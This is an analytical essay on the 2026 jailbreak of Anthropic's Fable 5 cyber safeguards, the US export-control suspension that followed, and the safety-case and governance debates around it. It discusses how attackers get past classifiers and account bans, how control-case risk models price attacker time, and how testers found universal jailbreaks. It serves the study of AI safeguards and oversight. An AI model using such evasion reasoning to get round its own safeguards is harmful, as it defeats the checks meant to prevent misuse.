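When they found no jailbreak, they applied the same rule of three and calculated the cost as if the search had produced three. This gives the lower limit of about $14,000, which is the same for Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the search also found nothing. The figure therefore reflects the size of the search as much as the strength of the safeguards. A search twice as large with no success would have roughly doubled it.

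Fourteen thousand dollars is also a small sum for a ransomware gang or a government. Clymer and colleagues define even a novice attacker as someone with up to $30,000 to spend, so FAR.AI's limit alone can't show that the remaining routes are too expensive. And if someone who finds a jailbreak posts it online, other attackers can use it without paying to find one themselves.

Account bans can make retries slower and harder. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of an attacker's requests, so the attacker needs 100 attempts on average to get one answer. If the developer bans an account after five blocked requests, the attacker would need about 20 accounts. If identity checks make each new account a day's work, one answer would take about 20 days. The same classifier would be much weaker if anyone could open a new account in a minute with a new email address.

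### Safety cases that include the response

A developer can combine all this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model couldn't give dangerous help even if it tried. In a control case, the developer accepts that it could and argues that the safeguards are sufficient. Fable 5 needs a control case because it has the same underlying skills as Mythos 5.

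Clymer and colleagues, who come from Redwood Research, MATS, MIT and the UK AI Security Institute, work through an example of a control case. They measure safeguards by the time that they cost an attacker. Skilled and well-paid testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each tester needs for each additional answer. If a tester does something that would normally lead to a ban, the developer adds the time it would take to get a new account. It then estimates the yearly risk:

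Risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of people who attempt the attack each year and D is the damage done by each success. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The safeguards change p in the following way:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

An attacker who can ask Q questions a day needs r/Q days to get r answers from an unguarded model. If the model has safeguards, the attacker also spends E(r) days evading them to get the same answers.

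Suppose an attacker needs 200 answers from a model and can get 10 a day, so the attack takes 20 days if the model has no safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the attack takes 80. If 50 in 100 would-be attackers would keep going for 20 days but only 5 would keep going for 80, the safeguards cut the number who get all 200 answers by 90%. The developer also subtracts the risk from attackers who would succeed without any AI model.

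A good measure of an extension's value is how long skilled testers take to get the blocked behaviour back. Blocking one technique only delays attackers until they find another. If testers find a replacement in an hour, the extension has added about an hour to E(r), even if it blocks 100% of the original attempts. If they need two months, it has probably put off most novices. Anthropic could have reported this delay, which would have been far more useful than its 99% figure.

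Safeguards can also fail after launch, so Clymer and colleagues include the developer's response in the argument. The developer keeps testing while the model is in use, looks for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, and repairs the safeguards or restricts access before the risk gets too high. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, but the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit because attackers need time to carry out their plans. A developer that can fix the problem within one month therefore stays within the limit.

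The three months come from invented inputs to a model that its authors stress is a toy. The model also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak makes the news. The month for repairs starts only when the developer learns of the problem. If the developer takes ten weeks to notice a secret jailbreak and another month to fix it, more than three months will have passed.

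There is some evidence that Anthropic notices misuse. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases from late 2025 to mid-2026 in which the company caught researchers seeking help with potentially dangerous biology. In May, a classifier flagged a request for help with a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The user, affiliated with a military research institute, then tried to reach less restricted models. Anthropic responded to such cases by banning accounts, blocking networks and limiting suspicious users to older models.

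These cases come from Anthropic's own report, though, and a list of people who were caught can't show how many went undetected. The chikungunya request also failed visibly, because it set off a classifier. A jailbreak that works may set off nothing, and the developer can then learn of it only from stored traffic or an outside report.

In June, Anthropic had a new classifier 18 days after it cut off access to Fable 5, well within the month that Clymer and colleagues allow. But Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make when a few requests can do serious harm, and they leave fast attacks as an open problem.

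## Who decides that a model may be released

In the United States, the developer has mostly judged whether the evidence for a guardrail is good enough to release the model. In June 2026 the government overruled Anthropic on Fable 5. Since then it has also reviewed the strongest models before release, under a framework that the White House has not published.

### The developer's own decision

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties the release decision to the model's risk level. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide. A board committee oversees the process and can reverse the decision.

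Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy long worked in a similar way. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were adequate. For models with dangerous weapons-related skills, the company had to test its safeguards against realistic attackers and show that it could find and fix jailbreaks promptly. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, before Fable 5 came out. The new version relies more on published risk reports and drops Anthropic's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

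Under OpenAI's framework, changing a guardrail can reopen the decision to release a model. The model needs a new review if OpenAI significantly changes the conditions under which people use it and the earlier report on its safeguards no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI itself judges which changes are significant. Narrowing a guardrail could count as a significant change. Adding a block seems less likely to, but even an extension deserves a check, because retraining can make a classifier worse against attacks it used to stop.

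The people who decide whether to release a model also run the businesses that profit from its release. Until June 2026, no US authority had limited the release of a frontier model.

### How the government stopped Fable 5

Anthropic told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that the government did not object. Two days after that report, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic claimed to have had explicit approval. These are different claims, since an official who doesn't object to a release hasn't necessarily approved it.

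Trust between Anthropic and the government was already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier fight over whether the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. More recently, the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

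The Amazon report reached the government when Andy Jassy mentioned his researchers' findings to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

The next day, Friday 12 June, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Anthropic says that in a 1 p.m. call it was given 90 minutes to take them down and no details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter came shortly after 5 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

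Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented. Under the US rules on "deemed exports", letting a foreign national use the technology inside the United States counts as exporting it, so Anthropic needed a licence even for its own foreign employees. Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction in the letter but threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

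### The talks and the return of the models

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday. Two days later the talks had reached an impasse. But by Thursday 18 June, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal that would restore access and include a joint method for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks were.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The government could approve its users by name, which it couldn't do for a product open to the public. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions listed in an annex to his letter. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*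 (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. He wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by them and had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

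The new classifier was one obvious change, and Anthropic had also made promises. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW summarised, Lutnick tied the lifting of the controls to Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks in its models. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* adds that the company agreed to work with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity. Anthropic separately offered to have its technical staff work alongside government evaluators and to set aside computing power for their tests.

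### What CAISI concluded

The only known account of CAISI's verdict comes from Anthropic, which says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published its own statement. It may not have been free to, because administration officials had reportedly told it in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety.

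CAISI is well placed to make this judgement. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the two bodies tested several versions of the company's classifiers on earlier models and found vulnerabilities both before and after release. But Anthropic's summary praises both sets of safeguards in the same terms, so it can't explain why the government stopped the model with the old set and approved it with the new one. It also doesn't indicate how much the extension improved the guardrail.

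Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. In July he told Congress that the directive was based on an evaluation of the risks of the model's spread, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was CAISI's job. Lutnick's letter arrived a day after Jassy's calls, so CAISI could have had little time to test the Amazon technique before the government acted.

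### The case for suspending the model

Officials haven't published a full argument for the suspension, but their remarks to reporters and on social media suggest one:

1. Without its safeguards, the model is too dangerous for public release.
2. Fable 5 was therefore safe to release only if its guardrail worked.
3. Amazon's researchers got past the guardrail.
4. Nobody could show how much more the technique would unlock, and Anthropic wouldn't fix the problem or withdraw the model.
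5. The government therefore had to stop access until the problem was fixed.

The first premise is Anthropic's own view. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, emphasized this in a post quoted in New Kerala's *US Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models Tied to Safety Fix* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, so it could hardly dismiss a jailbreak of the model as not serious. The premise also explains why the government left other companies' models alone. An administration official told Axios that those models weren't national security threats because they were below the level Mythos had set.

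Sacks's charge of inconsistency holds only if the jailbreak let people use the model as a weapon. Officials believed it did. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* includes an account that Amazon and five other companies unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Nothing published about the Amazon report supports that account, and in Anthropic's tests, weaker models could reproduce the known results.

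The fourth premise is the best reason for a suspension. On 12 June there was no public evidence of how well the technique worked on harder tasks. If it had worked on them, anyone with a subscription could have had a tool that was unusually good at writing exploits. It would be well worth going without Fable 5 for a few days to rule that out.

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak. Sacks says that officials asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was that the issue wasn't real and it would do nothing. Sources close to Anthropic deny that it refused a fix. A refusal to withdraw the model is more plausible, because Anthropic thought the finding was minor and kept the model up until the letter came. Anthropic could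 hardly have trained and tested a new classifier within the 90-minute deadline, so withdrawal was the only realistic way to comply.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't fully support what the government did. The controls covered both models, but the Amazon technique got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which didn't apply to Mythos 5's partners. For Mythos 5, the government was presumably worried instead about which foreign organisations had access. The controls also applied only to foreign nationals, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 available to Americans without fixing the jailbreak.

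### The case against suspending it

On the evening of the suspension, Anthropic set out its objections in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. They amount to this argument:

1. No developer can currently make a model that is completely resistant to jailbreaks.
2. The reported technique was narrow, and other public models could produce the same results.
3. The technique therefore gave attackers nothing that depended on Mythos-level skills.
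4. If such a finding were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models altogether.
5. The government therefore shouldn't have recalled Fable 5.

Few experts dispute that all models are vulnerable to jailbreaks in principle. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that this is because models learn the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples and never learn it perfectly. According to press accounts, officials nevertheless insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* argues that no such guardrails exist, and that the real issues are how severe a breach is and how fast the developer responds.

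But if a model is too dangerous to release without a guardrail, and every guardrail eventually fails, the cautious choice is to keep the model private. Anthropic's case for release therefore depends on a further claim that its combined defences make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and that monitoring will catch the rest before they do much harm. That may be true of Fable 5, but showing it requires evidence about this particular guardrail.

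The second premise is well supported for the results in the Amazon report. The third is less certain, because nobody has published a test of the technique on harder tasks.

Anthropic overstates the fourth point. The official told Axios that the government was concerned only with models at or above the level of Mythos, so older and weaker models could have stayed on the market despite their known jailbreaks. But more releases would be affected as other companies reached that level. Within two weeks, the government had asked OpenAI to delay the wider release of GPT-5.6.

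### The open letter

More than 100 security experts and technology executives made a broader case against the controls in "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", an open letter to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, led the group.

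The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said other models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi 2.7, could reproduce the reported behaviour, which they doubted counted as an offensive capability. They also noted that security workers had joked on launch day about how much Fable 5 refused to do. They warned that the controls would take tools away from defenders while openly available Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones.

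The letter's claim that the models aren't uniquely good seems right about finding flaws, since Opus 5 later did about as well as Mythos 5. But it seems wrong about exploiting them, because Mythos 5 wrote working exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Firefox test. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the signatories also say AI has generated working exploits at superhuman levels since 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, almost never developed exploits by itself. If the models weren't uniquely good at either task, Anthropic would have had little reason to put a special guardrail on Fable 5.

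The argument about defenders is stronger. Defenders lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at once, while attackers could keep using their other models. The Glasswing partners lost a tool they were using to secure important software, and most of them had nothing to do with the reported jailbreak.

The two sides mainly disagree about what to do while nobody knows how far a jailbreak extends. Officials wanted the model off the market until someone showed it was safe, while Anthropic wanted it to stay until someone showed real harm. A short precautionary pause is defensible when the developer itself won't release the model to the public without guardrails. The pause would have been much easier to defend if the government had given its reasons and named a test Anthropic had to pass to end it.

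### Was it legal, and was it fair?

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He said it relied on powers that Congress hadn't designed for publicly available AI systems, especially ones that customers use over the internet without downloading. In some cases, courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech, so the controls could be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Anthropic complied, and the government withdrew the controls after 18 days, so the legal questions remain open.

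The government had not released the order's text when Just Security examined it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so the analysis had to start from Anthropic's description. An 18 June letter to Lutnick, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), called the action a significant new use of export law that raised questions for the whole industry.

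Kessler testified that the directive had gone through no interagency review and hadn't needed one, so Commerce could impose the restriction by itself. By contrast, the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review a company's application for an export licence.

Members of Congress from both parties asked for clearer rules. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies more closely before funding more enforcement. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks export limits on frontier models may sometimes be justified, wanted a law setting out how the government tests and approves them. Anthropic likewise said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe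 releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| What the order sets up | Who is responsible | Deadline | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity clearinghouse | The Treasury, with the NSA, CISA and others | 2 July | Coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches |
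| Classified tests of AI models' cyber skills | The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | 1 August | Identify the models that need special attention |
| Voluntary framework for developers | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in consultation with others | 1 August | Give the government access to covered models before release |

The clearinghouse deals with flaws in ordinary software, and the order gives it no role in approving the release of AI models. The Decoder mistakenly describes it as a body that could have signed off on Fable 5.

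Under the framework, a developer can give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government also choose together which partners get early access. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, compares the 30-day limit with the 90 days allowed in a rejected draft from May. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

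The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Officials nevertheless told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order by releasing Fable 5 as it did. When the model came out on 9 June, the order was a week old and its framework wasn't due for almost two months. Anthropic can hardly have broken a procedure that didn't exist yet, but it may have ignored what officials expected. Sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the order.

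In practice, the review became less voluntary after June, because the risk of losing their best product in an afternoon gave companies a strong reason to take part. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they don't follow the order's pathway. Someone familiar with the Fable 5 episode had already described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

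A 30-day review might still not have prevented the June episode. Anthropic had already worked with the US government and others to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and Amazon's technique became an issue only after the release. The order includes no procedure for the government to follow when someone finds a jailbreak in a model that is already in use. CNAS proposes a standing process in which CAISI and the NSA would receive each report, reproduce the attack and variants of it, test it on models from across the industry, and rate the risk. The response would depend on the rating, from an ordinary patch to identity checks for users or, in the worst cases, an end to public access.

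### The unpublished framework

The administration says it finished the framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), meeting its deadline of 1 August. But the White House wouldn't disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

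The White House says it discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. It doesn't plan to release the details, according to Semafor. Politico's sources expected the cyber review to cover only the most advanced American models and to exempt cheaper ones.

By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for the rules to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that had read the rules were large, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large developer can plan its next model around the review, but a small one approaching the threshold may not know that the review exists or what the government will ask for.

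Semafor's columnist compares the review's secrecy to approving medicines by secret methods, which wouldn't inspire confidence. But he doubts that the government is hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. He thinks the review mostly gives the government early knowledge of new capabilities, including some that it may want for its own cyber operations and has good reason to keep private.

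There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Developers could train their models to do well on a published test, and detailed results could show attackers which skills to look for. Neither reason applies to the procedure. Without revealing any test questions, the government could publish who makes the decision, how long the review takes, what happens if a model fails and how a developer can appeal. *Fable's Return and Fallout* doubts that governments should intervene in releases at all, partly because large companies could capture the process, but argues that if governments do intervene, companies need to know the standards in advance.

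### OpenAI's staged releases

On 26 June, the day Lutnick approved the limited return of Mythos 5, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. The government had requested this, reportedly because of similar concerns about cyberattacks. OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

The government treated the two companies differently, mostly because of the timing. OpenAI had to delay a product that its customers hadn't used yet, while Anthropic had to withdraw one that people had already built into their work. Review before release is much less disruptive for users, though it draws less attention to the government's role. OpenAI complied but said it didn't think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" and, like Anthropic, wanted a repeatable process.

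OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages too, starting with selected organisations in September. The White House had its framework by then, but outsiders can't tell how far it influenced the rollout without knowing its contents. A staged release also doesn't prove government pressure, because a developer has its own reasons to start with customers it trusts. If testers find a jailbreak at that stage, the developer can extend the guardrail before the public has the model.

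### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release and tells developers what it finds, but it can't block a release. CNAS reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Citing Fable 5's system card, CNAS also reports that the institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks that use tools within days.

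By that account, the British testers may have got further than the Amazon researchers, who needed several manual steps. Anthropic may have fixed the weakness before launch, and the institute's findings didn't keep the model off the market. Three days after the release, the model was taken off the market because a finding that Anthropic considered minor reached people with the power to act on it, so the severity of a jailbreak evidently mattered less in June than who heard about it.

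In the European Union, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, but the Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model and require changes. If necessary, it can restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

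These powers come from a published law rather than a private letter with a 90-minute deadline. If a jailbreak like Amazon's appeared now, the Commission could ask Anthropic for its test results and require a better guardrail. But it can only restrict a model in Europe, so it couldn't have restored Fable 5 to European users in June. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at the time by how much they depended on decisions in Washington.

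### The accord and its first deadlines

In the autumn, the US administration gave developers more of the responsibility again. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a one-page accord that he called "self-policing". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, and bring in outside auditors. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February 2027.

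Officials and the companies set the first deadlines on 3 December, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its controls, and an independent board committee should have met to review its compliance.

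An outside auditor could check claims that the public now has to accept on the developer's word, such as Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the June classifier. But the accord is voluntary, so an auditor who thought a guardrail inadequate would have no legal power to stop a release. The developer would still decide first whether to release a model, and the Commerce Department could still send another letter.
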